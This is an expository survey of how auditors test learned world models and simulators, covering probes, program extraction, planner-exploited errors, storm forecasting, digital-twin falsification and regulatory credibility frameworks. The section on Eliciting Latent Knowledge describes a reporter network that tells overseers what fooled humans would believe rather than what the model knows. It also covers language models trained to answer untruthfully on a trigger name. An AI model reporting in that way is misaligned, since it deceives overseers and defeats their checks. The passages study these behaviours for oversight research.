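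Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, point out that requiring an agent to be good at every goal becomes unrealistic as goals get longer. They prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal cannot keep its failure rate within any fixed limit below 100% on goals of unlimited length. They therefore test one transition at a time. For the same valve, their bound is about 0.005 for a perfect agent and 0.017 for one that falls 10% short. Their procedure needs the true transition probability to issue a certificate, so it can only confirm that an agent has learned something the auditor already knows.

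Unlike probes, these methods don't require access to the network's weights, and they recover transitions as well as states. But the usual theorem shows that they recover the real environment, assuming the agent is competent in it, and an auditor often wants to know where the agent's own model is wrong. Richens and colleagues show that the same questions recover the agent's model if the agent chooses well according to it. A poor planner with a good model may not meet this condition, and a probe might then find information that the agent's choices don't reveal.

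### Turning a network into code

An auditor would have an easier job if the network could be replaced by a short program that does the same thing. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state h by the rule

new h = f(old h, next item).

This has the same form as a transition model. Their method, MIPS, looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly and simplifies its weights without changing what it does. It then groups the values of h into clusters and tries to match them to whole numbers or bits. For example, clusters at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are separated by multiples of 1.5, so they fit the formula 1.5k + 0.2, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. Finally, MIPS searches for a short formula that updates k and writes the result as a Python program.

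The hidden states of a network that had learned to add binary numbers formed four clusters. MIPS decoded these as two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. It recovered the addition method that children learn at school, without using any examples of human code.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, working from examples, solved 30 but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. Today's language models would probably do much better. But a program written only from examples might fit the data and still work differently from the network, whereas MIPS derives its program from the network's own calculations.

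The method is far from being able to handle a large world model. The 62 tasks included only those that a network had learned perfectly, and most were simple operations on lists of 10 or 20 numbers. MIPS also tries every way of matching clusters to bits, and the number of ways grows from 24 for two bits to 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. An Othello board, with three possible values for each of 64 squares, would need a different approach.

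### Giving latent variables a physical meaning

Another option is to make the network easier to read from the start. Ivan Ruchkin's group at the University of Florida develops *physically interpretable world models*, in which latent variables correspond to real quantities, such as positions and speeds. The method builds physical knowledge into training, so nobody has to label each picture with the true values.

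The tank shows how an equation can help. Suppose a network learns from camera pictures, and its loss requires one latent variable to fall by 10 each minute and rise by 20 for each minute the valve is open. A variable equal to twice the water level would change too fast to satisfy the loss. The level plus 50 would satisfy it, because adding a constant doesn't affect the changes. Requiring the variable to stay between 0 and 100 rules this out too, as long as the pictures include both an empty and a full tank. An engineer can then apply a safety limit directly to the variable.

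The equation has to be right. If the tank also leaks and the equation omits the leak, the network can't fit both the pictures and the equation exactly, and the variable labelled "level" will no longer exactly match the tank's level.

The university reports that one of the group's models outperformed standard world models at predicting safety on two common benchmarks. The model used no training data but performed about as well as supervised learning. These results are evidence that the model predicts well, but an auditor should also check whether a variable has its intended meaning by comparing it with instrument measurements, including in conditions where the built-in equation might fail.

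### When people don't know the answer

The Othello and taxi researchers could always compute the true state and use it to train their probes. In the Alignment Research Center's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked what to do when nobody knows the true state. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor takes a plan and forecasts what the security camera will show. Suppose a plan would let a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The forecast video would still appear to show the diamond, but the predictor might represent the theft internally, because the theft affects what the camera records.

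People could train a second network, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's activations and answer "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where they are sure of the answer. But at least two kinds of reporter could get all these cases right. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor represents, while a *human simulator* gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. The two give different answers only when the video would fool people, and those cases are missing from the training data because nobody can label them correctly. People therefore cannot tell from the data which kind of reporter they have trained.

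Mistakes in the labels make this worse. If a trick fooled the labellers in 20 of 10,000 training cases, the direct translator would appear to make 20 errors and the human simulator none, so training would favour the human simulator. The same problem arises for Scientist AI if "the water is safe" comes to mean "officials would say the water is safe".

One response is to give people more time, better instruments and help from other AI systems, so that they can label harder cases. Fewer tricks then fool them, but training could still produce a reporter that simulates these better-informed people and fails wherever they are still fooled.

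Another response is to favour simple or fast reporters. Working out what a person would believe sounds harder than reading one variable, so a preference for simplicity might favour the direct translator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu reply that the predictor may not have a variable for "the diamond is there". If it represents the vault very differently from us, translation could take more computation than simulating a person. The Othello results are mildly encouraging, since the board was easy to read once researchers found the right description. But the first attempt used the wrong colours, even though Othello has an obvious correct description.

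Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the world model from an agent's choices instead of using a reporter. This works only for goals at which the agent is competent. If training rewarded the agent whenever the camera showed a diamond, its choices may reveal how to keep a diamond on camera but nothing about how to keep one in the vault.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues searched a language model's activations, without using human labels, for a direction that gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation, since only one of the two can be true. The direction they found often predicted the correct answers. The next year, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that many other features pass the same consistency test, including the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt. The test can rule out some bad reporters, but a human simulator can also pass it.

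In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". The best probe, trained only on Alice's prompts, recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful answers when they tested it on Bob's. On questions harder than those in its training, it recovered 75%. A separate method, which looked for unusual activations without trying to interpret them, was also good at flagging the untruthful answers. Both results suggest that a network can keep correct information in a readable form while its output is wrong. But the researchers had built in the mistakes and knew every correct answer, so they could check the probe's accuracy, which nobody could do in the vault example.

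## When is a model accurate enough to plan with?

A model is accurate enough to plan with if it accurately predicts the results of the plans that the planner will choose. Developers usually measure average error on *held-out data* instead, meaning records they kept out of training. A model with a very low average error can still lead to bad plans, because errors build up over repeated predictions, situations change once the model is in use, and a planner tends to choose plans whose results the model overestimates.

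### Small errors add up

A planner usually needs predictions many steps ahead, so the model makes each prediction from its previous one. Suppose a model of the tank is wrong by 0.1 litres at every step. If it is equally likely to be too high or too low, the errors mostly cancel, and the predicted level is typically about 1 litre off after 100 steps. If it is always too high, the predicted level is 10 litres off, even though the single-step errors are the same size. Some systems also amplify errors. If each step makes existing errors 10% larger, an error of 0.1 grows to about 12 after 50 steps.

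Developers can reduce this problem by training a model on its own longer rollouts. *Back on Track* (2026) lengthens these rollouts gradually from 1 step to 16. A controller can also plan a short way ahead, take a new reading and plan again.

How far ahead is it safe to plan? *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives an exact answer for environments with finitely many states and actions. Let d be the largest difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones, over every state and action. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. A ranking mistake of size ε means that the model prefers one way of acting by more than ε while the other is really better by more than ε. Such mistakes are impossible if the planning horizon is no longer than

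H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/d ) ].

The horizon here is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the planner discounts rewards for each step of delay. With ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps when d = 0.01 and 101 steps when d = 0.0001, so making the model a hundred times more accurate makes the safe horizon only about nine times as long.

This guarantee is hard to use because d is a maximum. A model can be almost perfect on average and completely wrong in one rare state, which makes d equal to 1 and reduces the safe horizon to two steps. The paper also proves that small ranking mistakes are practically unavoidable when a planner can choose from a continuous range of behaviour. Any imperfect model then ranks some pair of options in the wrong order, even among those close to the best, unless it orders all the options correctly or rates them all the same.

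### Planners pick out the errors

Suppose the tank's logs come from a cautious operator who kept the level between 40 and 80 litres. A planner set to store as much water as possible will raise the level to 95 litres, where nobody has tested the model. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in which a model is tested and those in which it is used, and here the planner causes it.

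The planner also favors plans that the model overrates. Imagine 1,000 plans, of which one would really score 60 points and the other 999 would score 50. The model's predictions are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5, and the planner chooses the plan with the highest prediction. Among the 999 ordinary plans, the highest prediction will typically be about 66, so the planner finds the good plan only 12% of the time. If it compared just ten plans, including the good one, it would succeed 67% of the time, because there would be fewer ordinary plans that the model could overrate.

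Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found the same effect in published world models. In the Wall task, a simulated agent has to go through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model (DINO-WM) rates best, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. Its plans worked in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the model predicted that they were getting closer to the goal.

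The researchers traced the failures to a fault in the training data. In the pictures, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moved only one. The model learned both movements and had a normal error on held-out data, which contained the same fault. The planner chose actions that were much too large. Its final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

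Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner in this way. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was 8% or less. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. All of its planners earned less reward than the model predicted, but combining sampling with a more powerful, gradient-based search did not widen the gap.

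Frequent replanning can hide the problem. When the planner on Wall stopped each search after ten rounds and could make a second plan from where it ended up, it solved 88% of the tasks. This result is more reassuring when a mistake can be undone, as when a robot can walk back through a door, than when it can't, as when a tank has overflowed.

The accuracy a model needs depends on what people do with it. Wang and colleagues note that a learned simulator may be good enough to rank existing robot controllers but unsafe for optimising a new one. *CriticJEPA* (2026) applies a similar idea to planning by having another program propose the plans and using the world model only to judge them. If the proposals are sensible, the planner is less likely to choose a plan that looks good only because of the model's errors.

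### A program that passed its test and lost

A program can score perfectly on its acceptance test and still be a poor model to plan with. Aguilar Martín showed this with the chess-like game described earlier, which has a rule about games that reach 100 moves. The test compared a program's predictions with what happened in 40 games of random moves, and required 100% agreement.

Random players usually blunder long before move 100. In one measurement, only 3% of random games lasted that long, compared with 43% of games between competent planners.

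If a rule decides a fraction r of random games, each game misses it with probability 1 − r, so the chance that N independent games all miss it is

(1 − r)^N.

With r = 2.5%, this gives the earlier figures of 36% for 40 games and 0.6% for 200. Getting the chance below 5% takes 119 games. For a rule that decides one game in a thousand, it would take about 3,000.

To measure how much the missing rule weakens play, Aguilar Martín wrote a program by hand that was correct except for that rule. A planner using this program played 2,400 games against one using the full rules and scored 0.404 per game, counting a draw as half a win. The planner using the full rules scored 0.495 against itself. The program was right about more than 98% of the positions its planner reached, but the positions it got wrong often decided the game.

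Programs written by a language model did even worse. Of 20 that GPT-5.4 mini wrote from incomplete instructions, nine passed the test, and these scored only 0.345. None of the nine had an example of the rule in its 40 games, and every program whose games did include one failed. The test therefore worked when the games it used included the rule.

The expected harm from a missing rule is the points lost per game without it, multiplied by the chance that testing fails to reveal it. With 40 test games, this is 0.091 × 0.36, or about 0.03 points per game, and with 200 it is almost zero. Aguilar Martín picked this rule because it was rare in random play and important in skilled play, and such rules may be unusual. In Connect Four, every rule variant that strongly affected skilled play also decided at least 12% of random games, so 40 games would almost always reveal it.

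### One expert game

More random games would have fixed that test. Aguilar Martín also invented a game, Beacon, for which they hardly help.

Each of the two players has a secret type, 0 or 1. On each of eight turns, a player must make the one move that is safe for their type at that step, because the other move loses immediately. The players know their own types, so competent players always survive. They can work out each other's type from a single move. In a final round, each player guesses the other's type, and a player wins by guessing correctly when the opponent guesses wrong.

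Aguilar Martín wrote a program that deduced the opponent's type correctly until the final round, when it reversed the deduction. The test checked these deductions 8,156 times in 2,000 random games and found no errors. A random player survives all eight turns with probability 1/256, so both players survive in only one game in 65,536. The program then lost all 1,200 games against a correct program.

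The test rejected the program when just one of the 2,000 random games was replaced with a game between trusted expert players. That game reached the final round, and the test found four errors. The faulty program had no part in choosing the experts' moves, so its errors couldn't keep the test from reaching the positions it got wrong.

An *adversarial search*, which deliberately looks for failures, also found the fault, without an expert. It explored the longest lines of play first and reached the fault after 17 positions. But Beacon is unusually easy to search, because every unsafe move ends the game and leaves only one line to follow. In most games the number of positions grows exponentially with depth, and a search that finds no faults proves little unless it covers them all.

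Both methods also had the game's true rules to compare the program with. The nearest equivalent for a factory or hospital is a record of what skilled people did and what happened next, and that record may not include any emergencies.

### What a clean test proves

If a model passes N tests without a failure, how often might it still fail? Suppose its true failure rate is p. The chance of passing N independent tests is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). If p were larger than

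ln(1/δ) / N,

the chance of passing would be less than δ. So we can say, with confidence 1 − δ, that the failure rate is no higher than this. For 2,000 games and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the limit is 3.0/2,000, or about 0.15%. To support the claim that the tank overflows in at most one filling in a thousand, an operator would need to see about 3,000 fillings without an overflow.

The formula doesn't depend on how complicated the model is, so it works for a huge neural network as well as for a short program. That makes it one of the few guarantees for models that nobody can read. It holds only under two conditions, and both are easy to break.

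The developers must finish the model before anyone draws the test cases, because passing is much weaker evidence if they have already used failures on those cases to improve the model. Aguilar Martín gives a version of the limit that allows for this reuse by counting all the programs the developers might have written. Even for a program of 10,000 bits, about a kilobyte, it would take roughly 7,000 games to bring that limit below 100%, so it is much easier to draw new test games.

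The limit also applies only to situations sampled the same way as the tests. In Beacon, the faulty program's failure rate in random games was below the 0.15% limit, because only 0.0015% of those games reach the final round, but the program lost every game against a competent opponent. If half of the 2,000 test games had come from trusted experts, a result with no failures would have put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate in expert games. It would still have been weak evidence about games with players of a very different style.

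### Testing where the planner goes

The most direct remedy is to test the model in situations that the planner reaches, and a theorem supports this. Aguilar Martín proved that a model's errors can lower a planner's average score by at most the probability that, at least once in a game, the planner queries the model about a situation where it is wrong. This includes situations that the planner only simulates while comparing moves. A model can therefore be wrong about many things and still be safe to plan with, if the planner never queries it about them.

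Tian and colleagues offer a practical version of such a test. They run the planner as usual, carry out its plan after every round of the search, and count the problems that it solves after one round but fails after a later one. About 50 problems are enough for a first look. The test needs a simulator or a setting where failure is harmless, because many of the plans will fail.

Developers can also retrain the model on what they find. *SAFER* (2026), a system for self-driving cars, refits its model on the states its planner reaches. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) continues training with extra weight on the actions the planner tends to choose. But retraining changes the planner's choices, so the new model needs a new test. Retraining may also fail to fix the error. Tests on planners' games exposed the gap in the chess programs, but the extra examples didn't close it.

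On Wall, Tian and colleagues compared several remedies with the same planner. The table shows how often the final plan worked, without replanning.

| Method | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard planner | 39 |
| Three times as many candidate plans | 45 |
| No actions larger than those in the training data | 52 |
| Stopping the search at its best round | 56 |
| Penalty for disagreement among five models | 61 |
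| Round-trip check | 76 |
| Retraining on corrected data | 82 to 85 |

Correcting the data worked best, but someone first had to discover what was wrong with it.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The penalty for disagreement uses an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained models. The models should agree where data are plentiful but can differ more where data are scarce, so disagreement is a sign that the planner may be relying on a poor prediction. The penalty raised success on Wall from 39% to 61%, but the models had all learned from the same faulty records and could share the same mistake.

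Other warning signs did worse. Tian and colleagues tried to tell failing plans from working ones using the model's predictions alone, for example by checking whether the predicted outcome resembled the training data. None of these checks scored above 0.56 on Wall, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planner had already chosen plans whose predicted outcomes looked normal.

Planning is easier to trust when a model's uncertainty is *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time. But calibration is also an average over many predictions, so it can fail for the plan that gets chosen. In the example with 1,000 plans, the model could correctly report that its errors had a standard deviation of 5. The prediction for the chosen plan would still usually be about 16 points too high, more than three standard deviations, because the planner picked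 the plan with the highest prediction. A planner could correct for this by lowering the highest predictions, if it had information about how much the plans' true scores differ.

### A second opinion

An independent check may catch errors that a model's own uncertainty estimate misses. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that this estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where people need it most. The paper's system splits the task of checking a prediction into two easier checks: whether the predicted future is plausible at all, and whether the action could have led to it.

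One network learns from ordinary video to propose plausible futures. An *inverse model* then infers which action would lead to each future, using only the parts of the scene that matter for the action. The world model predicts that action's result. If the prediction differs from the proposed future, at least one of the networks is wrong. The robot tries the action for which the two differ most, and the result becomes new training data.

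For example, the first network might propose that a cup ends up on its side, and the inverse model might infer that a push near the rim would tip it over. If the world model instead predicts that this push would make the cup slide and stay upright, the robot should try it.

In nine simulated tasks, this method needed about half as much data as the alternatives and improved the resulting controllers by about 22%. Liu and colleagues use it to choose training data, so the results don't show that it could certify a model as safe. The check is also only partly independent, because the inverse model learns from the same action records as the world model.

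The round-trip check in the table above is a simpler use of the same idea. A small network estimates from the model's predicted states how much the agent moved in each block of five actions. The planner penalizes a plan if its actions add up to a different total. The check adds at most about 3% to planning time. It did not significantly help planners that were already working well, and in one such case success fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend testing a planner first and adding the check only if needed.

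### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting is a good test of these ideas because forecasters already use learned models and the rarest events do the most damage. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every training example with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above. They then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

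This version was about as accurate as one trained on everything when forecasting global weather and weaker storms, but none of its forecasts for the Category 5 storms reached the lowest pressures that occurred (the lower the pressure, the stronger the storm). Removing the same amount of data at random did not cause this problem, so it came from the missing storms.

The model's forecasts also agreed with one another even though they were wrong. Sun and colleagues trained five copies of the model from different random starting points and ran each one from 51 slightly different descriptions of the initial weather. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all of these forecasts showed the storm weakening at first, but its winds actually increased by 140 km/h in a day. A forecaster who trusted the forecasts because they agreed would have expected a moderate hurricane.

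The model could transfer some knowledge from one place to another. When the researchers removed strong storms in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, the model forecast strong storms in that ocean much better than the version trained without any strong storms. For 3 of 13 storms in the western Pacific, it did about as well as the model trained on all the data. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the same possibility for Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, since weather new to one region may have happened in another.

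Newer models are much better at forecasting cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the leading European physics-based system. Google DeepMind's FGN forecast the storm's position better than that system for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 in the comparison. Its advantage was larger near cyclones than across the whole world, so a global average can also understate a model's accuracy where it matters. But FGN tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and its range of forecasts was not well calibrated.

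Better training data may solve part of this. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that was also trained on a database of past cyclones and has produced live forecasts since June 2025. It predicts a storm's path as accurately as the best global models do more than a day later, and predicts intensity better than specialised physics-based models.

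Unusual events are still harder for AI weather models to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the rare typhoons that turn suddenly. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that physics-based models were also better at forecasting record-breaking extremes, a result that *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites.

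The success of the newer models is consistent with the experiment by Sun and colleagues, because the newer models trained on records that include strong storms. But it doesn't show how they would handle a storm stronger than any on record. Their developers could learn more by repeating the experiment, training a copy of a model without the strongest storms and testing whether it can forecast them.

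## Can records of the past certify a model's what-if answers?

Anyone can check a storm forecast by waiting, because the forecast doesn't change the storm. Predictions about treatments are harder to check because each patient gets one treatment, and the records never show how the same patient would have done on another. A model can therefore match every record and still be wrong about what a treatment does.

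### A drug that seems to kill

Suppose 1,000 people arrive at a hospital with the same infection, and half of them look gravely ill. Doctors notice this but don't record it. They give a drug to 400 of the 500 who look gravely ill, and to 100 of the other 500.

| Patients | Number who got the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill (500) | 400 | 60% | 40% |
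| Others (500) | 100 | 95% | 90% |

The drug helps both groups. But the records contain only treatments and outcomes, and in them 335 of the 500 treated patients survived (67%), compared with 400 of the 500 untreated patients (80%). A simulator trained on these records would reproduce both figures, and a planner using it would withhold the drug from everyone. In fact, 77.5% would survive if everyone got the drug and only 65% if nobody did. As with the boiler, more records wouldn't help, because how ill the patients looked affected both treatment and outcome but wasn't recorded.

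Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*. A *digital twin* is a simulator that predicts how a real process, such as a patient's illness, will respond to actions. They call a twin *interventionally correct* if its outcomes have the same probabilities as the real ones would, for every starting condition and sequence of actions. A correct twin must give the right survival rate for patients who start in the same condition and get the same treatment, but it does not have to predict which of them will survive.

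Records alone can't certify that a twin is correct in this sense. If some people in the records did not get a treatment, the records do not determine what would happen if everyone got it. The proof constructs a different world that would produce the same records. In our example, the treated patients in that world fare just as they did, but all 500 untreated patients would have died if they had taken the drug. If everyone took the drug, 33.5% would then survive instead of 77.5%. Statisticians have long known this result, but Cornish and colleagues think it is less familiar to people who work on digital twins.

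Records can in principle certify a model's what-if answers if whoever chose the actions relied only on recorded information and chance, a condition called *no unmeasured confounding*. This condition also holds if the recorded history and the action fully determine what happens next, as they might in some engineering systems. It may not hold for hospital records, which rarely include everything a doctor noticed.

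Complete records can also mislead. People with type 1 diabetes usually calculate their insulin dose from the carbohydrate in a meal, so large meals and large doses nearly always occur together. Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, trained a neural network on simulated patients who followed this routine. Its forecasts half an hour ahead had a typical error of 11.6 mg/dL, compared with 18.5 for the rule-based forecaster in Loop, an open-source insulin system.

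The researchers then let a planner choose doses using each forecaster. Glucose stayed in the healthy range 77% of the time with the network and 86% with Loop. The network's error in predicting glucose four hours ahead was 23 mg/dL for familiar combinations of meal and dose, but 63 for unfamiliar ones. Loop's error was about 50 in both cases. When the input included insulin but no meal, the network tended to underestimate how much the insulin would lower glucose, or even to predict that insulin would raise it.

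Lee and colleagues expect learned forecasters to outperform rules eventually, if the forecasters learn the separate effects of food and insulin. Their experiment also suggests a test that needs no new patients, which is to run the model with insulin alone and check that its predicted glucose falls.

### Proving a model wrong

Records can sometimes prove a twin wrong, though they can't prove it right. In the hospital example, 335 of the 1,000 patients took the drug and survived. If everyone had taken it, those 335 would still have survived, along with anywhere from none to all of the 500 who went without it. So the survival rate with the drug for everyone must lie between 33.5% and 83.5%, however the doctors decided whom to treat.

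The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. Let p be the share of people who had the treatment, y their average outcome, and lo and up the lowest and highest possible outcomes. Then

p·y + (1 − p)·lo ≤ average outcome if everyone had the treatment ≤ p·y + (1 − p)·up.

The distance between the bounds is (1 − p)(up − lo), so the bounds are tighter for more common treatments. If 90% of the patients had taken the drug and 67% of those had survived, the range would be only 60.3% to 70.3%.

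A twin that predicts 95% survival with the drug for everyone is outside the original range, so it must be wrong unless the sample was unrepresentative by chance. Cornish and colleagues account for this possibility with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With 1,000 patients and 1,000 runs of the twin, each figure has a margin of 4.3 percentage points. The range's upper bound rises to 87.8%, but the lower limit of the twin's prediction is 90.7%, which is still too high. A prediction of 90% would have a lower limit of 85.7%, so refuting it would take more data.

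The bounds also fail to rule out the simulator that learned from the hospital's records. It predicts 67% survival with the drug, which is within the range of 33.5% to 83.5%, and 80% without it, which is within the range of 40% to 90%. Yet it is wrong about whether the drug helps or harms. Bounds of this kind can never settle that question on their own, because they always allow for the treatment having no effect on average.

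Manski advises starting with the weakest assumptions and then seeing what stronger ones add. Suppose the doctors say they gave the drug to sicker patients. We can then reasonably assume that the untreated patients would have done at least as well on the drug as the treated ones did, which raises the lower bound with the drug to 67%. We can also assume that the treated patients would have done no better without the drug than the untreated ones did, which lowers the upper bound without it to 80%. The simulator's two predictions are now the most pessimistic about the drug that are still possible. This should make a reviewer suspicious, though it doesn't refute the simulator.

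Sequences of treatments are harder to test. With 25 possible treatments an hour for four hours, there are 390,625 sequences, and so few patients follow any one of them that the simple bounds are almost useless. Cornish and colleagues get tighter bounds by using readings taken during treatment to help choose groups of patients in which a particular sequence was common. But if a patient leaves the sequence after two hours, nobody knows what the later readings would have been. If the patient's readings fit the group up to that point, the method keeps the patient in it and assumes the best or worst possible outcome. The researchers prove that these bounds are valid and that tightening them would require further assumptions.

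### Testing a simulated body

Cornish and colleagues tried their method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body used for medical training and research. They compared the simulator with MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center for 2001 to 2012. They used the first four hours of care for 11,677 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records included 17 facts and measurements for each patient, along with hourly doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Combining five dose levels of fluids with five of vasopressors gave 25 possible treatments.

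The researchers used 583 of the patients to choose what to test and the other 11,094 for the tests. Each test concerned one physiological quantity at one hour, after one sequence of treatments, in a group defined by sex, age and whether earlier readings were high or low. There were 721 such combinations, each with two hypotheses: that Pulse's average was not below the lower bound, and that it was not above the upper one. Quantities like sodium have no obvious limits, so the researchers cut off each one at the 20th and 80th percentiles of the relevant readings. They then simulated 26,115 patients.

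The tests rejected 85 of the 1,442 hypotheses, after a correction that kept the chance of even one false rejection to 5% or less.

| Quantity | Hypotheses tested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 94 | 24 |
| Sodium | 94 | 21 |
| Potassium | 94 | 13 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 |
| Calcium | 88 | 5 |
| Glucose | 96 | 5 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure | 70 | 3 |
| Bicarbonate | 90 | 2 |
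| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 |
| Five others, including heart rate | 576 | 0 |

Manski's simpler bounds led to only 22 rejections among 690 hypotheses. Pulse's values were consistently too low for chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose. Developers can start by investigating these errors, and doctors have a reason to rely less on those outputs.

The rejections don't show which part of Pulse is at fault. Users can set only seven of the 17 quantities at the start of a simulation, and Pulse sets the other ten to default values. Of the 85 rejections, 83 concern quantities that start at a default, so some of the errors may come from the starting values rather than from how Pulse models treatment.

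Comparing Pulse directly with the records would have been misleading. In one pair of tests on bicarbonate, the bounds refuted Pulse only in the case where it was closer to the recorded averages.

The tests did not confirm the 1,357 hypotheses they did not reject. Pulse passed all 162 heart rate tests, but wide bounds or small groups may explain this. Some treatments were also rare. Patients received neither fluids nor vasopressors in 36% of the 46,708 recorded hours, but received the highest vasopressor dose without fluids in only 145. The tests included only treatment sequences that at least one of the 583 patients had received. Cornish and colleagues also warn that a twin that was accurate for these patients could be wrong about future ones because of distribution shift.

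The method uses only the twin's outputs, so an auditor could apply it equally well to a neural network.

### What experiments add

If a coin toss decided who got the drug, gravely ill patients would be about equally common in both groups. Survival rates would then be close to the true 77.5% and 65%. With 200 patients in each group, a trial would detect this difference about four times in five.

A trial provides direct evidence only about the treatments it includes and the kind of patients who enrol. No hospital could try all 390,625 treatment sequences. Taufiq (2024) points out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* that trials can also be expensive, slow or unethical. Doctors can't give people random overdoses of insulin to check a simulator's predictions. Even an ethical trial can need thousands of patients to measure a rare harm.

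Small experiments within a safe range are often possible. The operator of the tank from the first section could close the valve at random levels between 50 and 70 litres. This would remove the confounding from the log, but it wouldn't show how the valve behaves at 95 litres, where mistakes do the most harm. Choosing the most informative experiments reduces the number needed, but it doesn't make dangerous ones acceptable.

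### Accepting a model for a stated use

Regulators often have to decide whether to rely on a model that nobody can fully certify, and they usually ask whether it is good enough for a particular decision. The best-known example is the diabetes simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova. Lee and colleagues used it in their experiment, and GlucoseBench is also based on it.

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator in place of animal trials for preclinical testing of closed-loop control strategies, according to *In Silico Preclinical Trials*. These strategies use glucose readings to adjust insulin automatically. The review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes the simulator as having 300 virtual patients, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children, and simulating errors in the glucose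 sensor and insulin pump. Developers still had to run clinical trials in people. Cobelli (2022), in *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, estimates that skipping the animal trials saves years.

The clinical trials then showed that dangerously low blood sugar was much more frequent in real patients than in virtual ones, as the simulator's developers reported in *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014). By then, they had changed how the simulator models insulin's action at low glucose levels and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*.

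Another error lasted longer, until the 2017 version. The simulator left out changes in insulin sensitivity over the day, so the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner (*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* describes the correction). These errors did limited damage because supervised trials in people followed the simulator's accepted use. If the simulator had replaced those trials too, the first error might not have been found until patients were at home.

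Engineers have a standard procedure for such decisions, V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for medical devices. "V&V" stands for *verification*, checking that the software solves its equations correctly, and *validation*, checking its results against reality. Developers first state the question they want to answer and the model's *context of use*, its exact role in answering it. They then assess the *model risk*, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. The greater the risk, the more evidence they need.

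The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends that medical device makers take a similar approach. In an earlier draft, the agency said that companies often gave no clear reason to believe their models, as Lenz (2022) reported on a law firm's blog. The final version covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. According to MedTech Intelligence, it doesn't apply to standalone machine-learning models.

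A separate FDA draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers AI models that support decisions about drugs. It takes its basic concepts from V&V 40 and sets out seven steps: define the question, define the context of use, assess the risk, plan how to establish credibility, carry out the plan, document the results, and decide whether the model is adequate.

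Two invented examples in the draft illustrate the risk assessment. In the first, a drug occasionally causes a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials spent 24 hours under observation in hospital. A company wants an AI model to decide which participants can go home. The model risk is high because the model has high influence (nothing else enters the decision) and a mistake could have serious consequences (someone could have the reaction without proper treatment nearby).

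In the second example, an AI system inspects images of vials to check that they contain the right amount of an injectable drug. A mistake could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But staff also measure the contents of a sample from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and its overall risk medium.

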